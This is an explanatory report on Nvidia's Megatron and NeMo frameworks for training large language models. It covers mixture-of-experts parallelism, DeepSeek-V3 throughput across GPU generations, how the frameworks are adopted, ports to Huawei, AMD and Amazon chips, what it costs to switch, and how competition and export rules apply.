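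In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar let most of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reported that the claims of direct infringement and of contributing to infringement by others survived. Tigar dismissed the claim of vicarious infringement, which means profiting from infringement that one could have stopped, but let the authors try again. The court has not yet decided whether Nvidia infringed any copyrights. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the two sides until February 2027 to gather evidence and sets a hearing for August 2027 on whether the authors can represent a larger class.

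### Why mixture-of-experts models upset the old recipe

In the models described so far, every token uses every parameter, so a larger model needs more arithmetic for each token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model loosens that link. It replaces the two-layer network in most transformer layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If x is the token's vector, the layer computes

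MoE(x) = the sum of pᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x) over the K chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 such experts per MoE layer and uses eight for each token. It has 685 billion parameters, including 14 billion in an add-on that predicts additional future tokens, but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the rule of six operations per parameter, training takes about 222 billion operations per token, compared with 4.1 trillion for a model of the same size that used all its parameters.

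Memory use doesn't fall in the same way, because the GPUs must store all the experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an Nvidia technical report from March, breaks down the memory for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs with 16-bit numbers. Each GPU would need 36 GB for weights and gradients, 32 GB for the optimizer and 131 GB for activations. The total of almost 200 GB is two and a half times what an H100 holds.

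The older method used tensor parallelism inside a server and pipeline parallelism between servers. It suited ordinary transformers because their matrices are large. An expert's matrices are small, so cutting them into eight slices leaves each GPU with too little work. Pipeline parallelism alone would need so many stages that the pipeline bubble would become very large.

Nvidia's engineers therefore use expert parallelism, which Google's GShard introduced. Each GPU holds a few whole experts, and the software sends tokens to them. This keeps the matrices intact but adds communication, which can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time without optimization.

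### Route, dispatch, compute, combine

A token passes through an MoE layer in four steps. In the first, the router multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix to get one score per expert, converts the scores into weights, and selects the experts with the highest weights. Small numerical differences can change this selection. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the answers and another trains the model on them. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can send the same token to different experts, so the model being trained on an answer differs slightly from the one that generated it.

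Next comes dispatch. Each GPU sorts its tokens by expert and sends them to the GPUs that hold those experts. This exchange is called an all-to-all, because every GPU may have something to send to every other. If a GPU starts with T tokens and the experts are spread over e GPUs, it sends about

T × K × (e − 1)/e

vectors. With a sequence of 4,096 tokens, eight experts per token and 64 GPUs, that is about 32,000 vectors for one layer. Spreading the experts over more GPUs hardly changes this number, but more of the traffic then has to use the slow links between servers.

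Each GPU then runs its experts on the tokens it received. Megatron-Core groups the multiplications for all local experts into one operation, because many small ones would leave the GPU partly idle. Even so, matrix multiplication takes less than half the running time in DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 70% in Llama 3 405B, a model without experts. Sorting tokens, moving data and starting many small operations take up much of the rest.

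In the last step, a second all-to-all returns the results to the GPUs that the tokens came from, where the software adds them up. If it multiplied each expert's output by its weight pᵢ at the end, which is the natural method, the GPU would have to keep every expert's output in memory to compute the gradient for pᵢ in the backward pass.

Megatron-Core avoids this by applying the weight earlier. An expert is a two-layer network, and its second matrix, W, acts linearly, so for any vector v

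pᵢ × (Wv) = W(pᵢ × v).

The software can therefore multiply by pᵢ before applying W and get the same answer, provided that the expert adds no constant terms. The gradient for pᵢ then depends only on v, which the GPU can recompute from numbers it already has to keep. For DeepSeek-V3, this saves about 26 GB per GPU without slowing training. Recomputing a few other cheap operations saves 42 GB more, and storing some activations as 8-bit numbers saves a further 16 GB. If these savings don't overlap, training still needs about 115 GB per GPU, which is more than an H100 has.

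### Parallel Folding

Experts make up only part of each layer in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. The attention block has large matrices that benefit from tensor parallelism, and with long texts it also benefits from context parallelism, which divides a sequence among GPUs. Earlier MoE frameworks used the same parallel layout for the attention and expert blocks. They formed expert groups only from GPUs that held different data-parallel copies of the model, so the degree of expert parallelism could not exceed the number of copies.

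Nvidia illustrates the problem with 256 GPUs in four pipeline stages, or 64 GPUs per stage. Attention uses four-way tensor parallelism, two-way context parallelism and eight copies:

4 × 2 × 8 = 64.

With eight copies, the experts can be spread over at most eight groups. If the model had DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts, each group would hold 32. The four-way tensor parallelism would also split each expert, so each GPU would hold a quarter of every expert in its group.

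Parallel Folding, Megatron-Core's solution, lets the same 64 GPUs form different groups for the two blocks. Attention keeps its 4 × 2 × 8 layout, while expert parallelism in the MoE block rises from 8 to 64, so each GPU holds four complete experts. Only the pipeline stages must be the same for both blocks.

Parallel Folding also lowers the minimum number of GPUs a job needs. Combining eight-way context parallelism with eight-way expert parallelism used to require 64 GPUs, because the software multiplied the two numbers. With folding, the same eight GPUs can do both. If they are in one server, both kinds of traffic stay on NVLink.

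### DeepSeek-V3 on three generations of hardware

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives these speeds for DeepSeek-V3, with sequences of 4,096 tokens:

| GPUs | Main number format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 1,412 |
| 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 3,298 |
| 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 4,020 |
| 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 4,730 |

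Together, the 256 GB300s processed 84% as many tokens per second as 1,024 H100s. In all these tests, the router had to give every expert an equal share of tokens. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and GPUs with less work must wait for the busier ones, so training is likely to be slower.

The H100 and GB200 runs both spread the experts over 64 GPUs, but they needed different settings. An H100 server connects eight GPUs by NVLink, so the 64 GPUs occupied eight servers. With the standard dispatch software, traffic between servers would have taken nearly half of each training step. Nvidia switched to DeepEP, a faster dispatch library from DeepSeek, and overlapped the remaining communication with computation. Overlapping takes extra memory, which was scarce on the 80 GB chips. Nvidia freed memory by using 8-bit numbers, recomputing more activations and dividing the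 model into eight pipeline stages.

A GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs by NVLink, so all 64 fit inside it and the team didn't need to overlap the expert traffic. Each GPU also has 192 GB of memory, so four pipeline stages were enough, attention needed no tensor parallelism, and the software had less to recompute. The CPU now limited speed because it couldn't send commands to the GPU fast enough. Nvidia's engineers used CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it with little help from the CPU. A recording needs data of fixed sizes, and the number of tokens per expert changes at every step, so they recorded attention and routing but not the experts.

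In a later post, Nvidia reported 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s and called it a world record. It compared this with 606 TFLOP/s from "earlier GB200 NVL72 results" and called this a gain of about three times "in a single generation". Megatron-Core kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU when scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

The exact ratio is 2.7, and most of it did not come from the new chip. The March figures make it possible to divide the gain into steps:

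| Step | From | To | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early GB200 result to March GB200 result | 606 | 1,048 | 1.73 times |
| GB200 to GB300, both in March | 1,048 | 1,233 | 1.18 times |
| March GB300 result to the record | 1,233 | 1,648 | 1.34 times |

Only the middle step changes the hardware. The other two together give a speedup of about 2.3 times, which comes from better software and settings on chips Nvidia already had. A new number format can't explain the whole first step, since GB200 reached 857 TFLOP/s in March even with 16-bit numbers. The split is approximate, because newer software may help one chip more than the other. Still, someone replacing a well-tuned GB200 system with GB300 should expect a gain much closer to 18% than to threefold. This reading is supported by the same post, according to which software made the same GB300 system 1.5 times as fast in six months.

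### Low precision and Nemotron 3

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory and let GPUs multiply faster, but they can represent only a narrow range of values. The software therefore scales numbers in blocks before rounding them. One of NeMo's 8-bit recipes uses blocks of 128 by 128 for weights and 1 by 128 for activations, so an unusually large value affects precision only within its own block. Megatron-Core keeps sensitive parts of the calculation in higher precision.

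On GB200, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers made DeepSeek-V3 train 22% faster. A much larger gain was unlikely, because matrix multiplication takes less than half the running time. If it took half, doubling its speed would make each training step only a third faster. The switch also puts more strain on the CPU, since converting numbers adds operations and the GPU finishes each one sooner.

Megatron-Core also supports training in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Four-bit activations take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones, but only some activations can be stored this way. None of the March speed tests on DeepSeek-V3 used 4-bit numbers.

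Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 models with Megatron-Core. The models combine experts and attention with Mamba layers, which process text in sequence without comparing every pair of tokens. The two larger models, Super and Ultra, also use a design called LatentMoE to reduce the amount of data sent to and from the experts. After the router chooses the experts for a token, the software compresses the token's vector, sends the shorter version to those experts, and expands the result. The design also reduces arithmetic because the experts work on shorter vectors.

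## Who trains with these frameworks, and how far they tie users to Nvidia

Many developers outside Nvidia train with Megatron-LM, often by forking it (copying the code and modifying the copy). Two open projects did so early. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, combined Megatron-LM with DeepSpeed to train GPT-NeoX-20B. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), Black, Biderman and colleagues described this 20-billion-parameter model as the largest of its kind with public weights, as far as they knew. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, used a similar combination to train a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training took 3.5 months on a French public supercomputer.

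Amazon trained some of its largest Titan models with NeMo, and in 2024 Nvidia named the startups Reka AI and Codeium as users of Megatron-Core. A Codeium engineer said the company could adopt new training techniques by turning on a flag in the library, which left its staff free to work on data. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published a Megatron-LM version of Muon, an optimizer newer than Adam.

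The best-documented public project is Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers forked Megatron-LM and ran it in software containers based on Nvidia's own. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the larger model took about three months and over 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs at a time. The Alps supercomputer has four of these GPUs per server, so the team fixed tensor parallelism at four. A new activation function, xIELU, failed to compile with some versions of the containers, so engineers at the supercomputing centre rewrote it directly in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs.

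Some users work at a much smaller scale. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes using Megatron-Bridge to train models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs.

### ByteDance's MegaScale

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built its production system, MegaScale, on top of Megatron-LM. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares the two systems on a 175-billion-parameter model, using 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation. Useful arithmetic was 41.2% of the GPUs' theoretical peak with Megatron-LM and 55.2% with MegaScale. Training on 300 billion tokens would take 2.37 days with Megatron-LM and 1.75 days with MegaScale.

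Better software explains only part of this gain. The team also added its changes one at a time on 256 GPUs, starting from 47.7% of the peak:

| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Running attention and the two-layer network side by side | 4.6 |
| Limiting attention to a window of nearby tokens | 1.0 |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 6.2 |
| Faster versions of individual operations | 1.7 |
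| Data loading and other fixes | 1.1 |
| A different optimizer, with batches three times as large | 3.0 |

The first two changes alter the model, and the last alters how it learns. Together, the three account for 8.6 of the 17.6 points. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, losses were similar with and without the first two changes, so ByteDance probably gave up little quality. But someone training an unchanged transformer would likely get a smaller advantage than the headline 1.34 times.

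MegaScale also dealt with problems that matter only on very large clusters. Megatron-LM took 1,047 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to set up communication between 2,048 GPUs. One of ByteDance's production runs, on more than 10,000 GPUs, restarted over 100 times in several weeks. At 17 minutes each, those restarts would have taken more than a day in total. Jiang and colleagues traced much of the delay to PyTorch's communication code and replaced part of it. *ByteScale* (2025) describes how ByteDance later extended MegaScale to texts of up to 2 million tokens on more than 12,000 GPUs.

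### Developers who use other software

In June 2026, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer remarked that open pretraining code keeps turning out to be a fork of Megatron. Others replied with exceptions, and there are important ones. DeepSeek trained V3 with its own framework, HAI-LLM. The American nonprofit Ai2 wrote OLMo-core for its open models, and Google trains Gemini with JAX, its own framework, on TPU chips. Beyer's remark also covers only open code. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training software, so outsiders can't tell how much of it, if any, comes from Megatron-LM.

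The Korean company Upstage compared several frameworks for Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, and rejected Megatron-LM. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes Megatron-LM as having "high potential" but a large, complex codebase that was hard to debug, and says its speed was unstable on this model. Upstage chose TorchTitan, a training system from the PyTorch developers, which was over 50% faster than DeepSpeed.

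Upstage found that neither tensor nor expert parallelism helped on its 480 Nvidia B200 GPUs. It relied on PyTorch's version of ZeRO-3, which divides the model's storage among GPUs. Training speed fell from 5,500 tokens per second per GPU on 16 servers to 4,267 on 60. The engineers then split the 60 servers into six groups of ten, each holding one full copy of the model. This kept most communication within a group, and speed rose to 5,400. Further fixes raised it to 7,200. A team training a model of around 100 billion parameters can therefore do without most of Megatron's parallel methods, although Upstage had to do a lot of its own tuning.

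Nvidia has published a direct comparison of Megatron-Core and JAX training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of its GB300 GPUs. Megatron-Core's record was 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU and JAX reached 1,025, so Megatron-Core was 1.6 times as fast. This gives an estimate of how much speed a developer might lose by giving up Megatron-Core while keeping the same hardware. It can't show how a rival chip would perform, because both programs ran on Nvidia chips. The gap may also be temporary, since Nvidia's engineers made JAX almost ten times as fast on this task in six months, and TorchTitan about six times as fast, through software alone.

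Leaving Megatron is thus quite different from leaving Nvidia. Upstage and DeepSeek did the former while still training on Nvidia GPUs.

### Which parts depend on Nvidia

Lock-in means that a user depends on one supplier because switching would take too much time, be too expensive or reduce performance too much. Some layers of the software lock users in more than others.

The parallel methods hardly tie users to Nvidia. Narayanan and colleagues and other Nvidia teams published them in detail, and splitting a matrix by columns works on any chip that can multiply matrices. Most of Megatron's own code is also portable in principle, since it is open-source Python that runs on PyTorch, which supports chips from several makers.

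The stronger ties to Nvidia come from the underlying software. Megatron-Core uses CUDA Graphs, NCCL for communication, Transformer Engine for fast low-precision operations, and HybridEP to send tokens to experts. All four are specific to Nvidia GPUs or began on them, so running on another chip requires an equivalent of each one used. Megatron-Core's modular design makes replacing them somewhat easier. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* explains that a developer can, for example, replace the software that dispatches tokens without changing the experts' calculations.

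The settings are the least portable part. Nvidia writes recipes for specific models on specific hardware. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), for example, cites one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 racks. These recipes are of little use on a rival's chips. But customers also have to retune when they move between Nvidia chips, as the DeepSeek-V3 tests on H100 and GB200 showed, so only some of the retuning work comes from leaving Nvidia.

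### Ports to Huawei chips

Chinese developers have a strong reason to try porting Megatron to other chips, because US export controls restrict their access to Nvidia's best ones. Huawei makes the Ascend line of AI chips and CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. Huawei's MindSpeed library adapts Megatron to Ascend chips.

Huawei used MindSpeed and Megatron to train Pangu Ultra, an ordinary transformer with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens and 8,192 Ascend chips. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), the layout was eight-way tensor parallelism within each server, eight pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model:

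8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192.

This follows Narayanan and colleagues' advice for Nvidia clusters. Their interleaved schedule worked on Ascend too. With p pipeline stages, m microbatches and v groups of layers per chip, the pipeline bubble as a share of total time is

((p − 1)/v) / ((p − 1)/v + m).

The formula for the share of time that chips sit idle does not depend on who made them. Huawei's figures imply 16 microbatches per copy of the model. With one group of layers per chip, the formula gives an idle share of 7/23, or about 30%. With six groups per chip, it gives 6.8%, the value that Huawei reports.

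With these methods and careful balancing of the pipeline stages, the Ascend chips did useful arithmetic at about 43% of their peak rate. Huawei raised this to over 52% with further work, much of it on operations written for Ascend. One of them splits matrix multiplication and communication into small pieces so that they can overlap. *MindVL* (2025), which describes another Ascend training system, likewise warns that simple adaptations of CUDA-based frameworks are costly and slow. Huawei's 52% is higher than the 47-48% that Nvidia reports for large ordinary transformers on H100s, but this doesn't mean that Ascend is faster, because each percentage is relative to a different chip's peak.

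Developers can also adapt the model to the chip. Before training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, Huawei simulated around 10,000 possible designs. Ascend multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16, so the engineers recommend dimensions that are multiples of 256, which still divide evenly into blocks after the software splits them. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that, in the simulations, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66. A model designed this way may run less well on other hardware, so moving to Ascend can create a new dependence on Huawei.

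Other groups have trained large models on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a series of models from China Telecom and Huawei, ranging from 105 billion to over a trillion parameters. In November 2026, China Telecom released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview. Faisal (2026) reports in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* that this model has 285 billion parameters and was trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. The developers used MindSpore, Huawei's own machine-learning framework, so they replaced Nvidia's software rather than porting it.

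These are substantial models, but Chinese chips have not yet caught up in training. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running finished models but were struggling with training. That month, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had post-trained the model. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computation than pretraining.

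Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) noted that Chinese labs are now trying to move the earlier stages too. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In December 2026, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reported that ByteDance had finished pretraining its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. ByteDance built MegaScale for Nvidia GPUs, so this is evidence that a company can invest heavily in Megatron-based software and still train on other hardware.

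### Ports to AMD and Amazon chips

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, has its own programming platform, ROCm, and a counterpart to NCCL called RCCL. The startup Zyphra used both with a fork of Megatron-LM to train ZAYA1 on AMD's MI300X GPUs. ZAYA1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, of which each token uses 760 million. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes the port to AMD in unusual detail.

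Some parts needed new code. The team tried Nvidia's Transformer Engine routine for layer normalization on AMD's platform, found it too slow, and wrote a replacement. It also wrote new routines for the Muon optimizer. For matrix multiplication, the team searched AMD's libraries for the fastest method for each matrix shape and stored the results in tables that the training software loads.

The connections between GPUs caused a different problem. Most training software assumes that a switch links the GPUs in a server, as in Nvidia's systems, so that any subset of them can communicate at full speed. An MI300X instead has a separate link of 64 GB per second to each of the other seven GPUs. If n GPUs take part in an operation, each can use

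(n − 1) × 64 GB per second.

The bandwidth is 448 GB per second with all eight GPUs, but only 192 with four and 64 with two. Four-way tensor parallelism, a natural choice on some Nvidia systems, would leave more than half of the bandwidth unused. Anthony and colleagues therefore recommend either spreading such methods over the whole server or not using them.

They conclude that AMD's hardware and software are mature enough for competitive large-scale pretraining. Some of them work for AMD or for IBM, which also took part in the project, so they had an interest in that result. ZAYA1 is also a fairly easy test of a Megatron port. It is small enough that the first phase needed only data parallelism, with the optimizer's data divided among GPUs. The team added context parallelism for longer texts but did not need tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) leaves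 much larger models and other parallel layouts to future work.

In September 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* presented a 16-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on AMD's MI300X and MI325X GPUs, along with its training code. The model is twice the size of ZAYA1 but far smaller than the largest models trained on Nvidia or Huawei chips.

Amazon used NeMo on Nvidia hardware for Titan and also adapted NeMo Megatron to its own Trainium chips. A customer can therefore keep much of a familiar interface while its engineers replace the layers beneath it.

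### What a switch costs

Converting data and models is probably the smallest part of the work of switching frameworks. The Apertus team's training text took up 63 terabytes in Megatron's format, but preparing all of it took only about 60 server-hours with the best settings. Megatron-Bridge already converts finished models. Moving a half-finished training run is harder, because the new software also has to read the optimizer's data and divide it among a different number of chips.

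Lost speed can be much more expensive. A three-month run takes almost four months if the new system is 20% slower on the same number of chips. Cheaper or more available chips can make up for this, so a buyer has to compare the cost of the whole run, not just the speed of each chip.

The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Engineers must replace libraries, search for new settings and check that the new chip computes the same results as the old one. The TeleChat3 team developed procedures for comparing individual operations and complete runs. Even a much smaller project can need help from the chip's supplier. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image model on 224 Chinese accelerators, which required "substantial software engineering" together with engineers from Sugon, the system's supplier. Nvidia's customers need specialists too, but more engineers already know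 its tools.

These costs favour large developers. ByteDance can spread the cost of a port over many models and thousands of chips, but a university group training one model on eight GPUs would gain little from porting.

### Competition and export rules

Competition authorities have paid more attention to CUDA than to the training frameworks built on it. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA, which it described as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that AI developers need. The authority was assessing the market, not ruling that Nvidia had broken the law. Its concern is consistent with the experience of developers who ported Megatron, who kept its parallel methods but spent much of their effort replacing what CUDA and its libraries provide.

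Nvidia needs a US export licence to sell its most advanced GPUs to China, but developers there can download, change and share Megatron-LM and the open NeMo libraries without one. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover software that its owner has published without restrictions on further distribution, apart from some encryption software. Posting code on a public website counts as publication, and Nvidia has posted both on GitHub under open-source licences.

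The US government therefore can't withhold the existing code the way it withholds chips. Even if Nvidia stopped publishing new versions, the old ones would remain in circulation. Huawei has already adapted Megatron to its own hardware. CUDA would be easier to withhold, because Nvidia distributes important parts of it only as compiled programs and restricts their redistribution.
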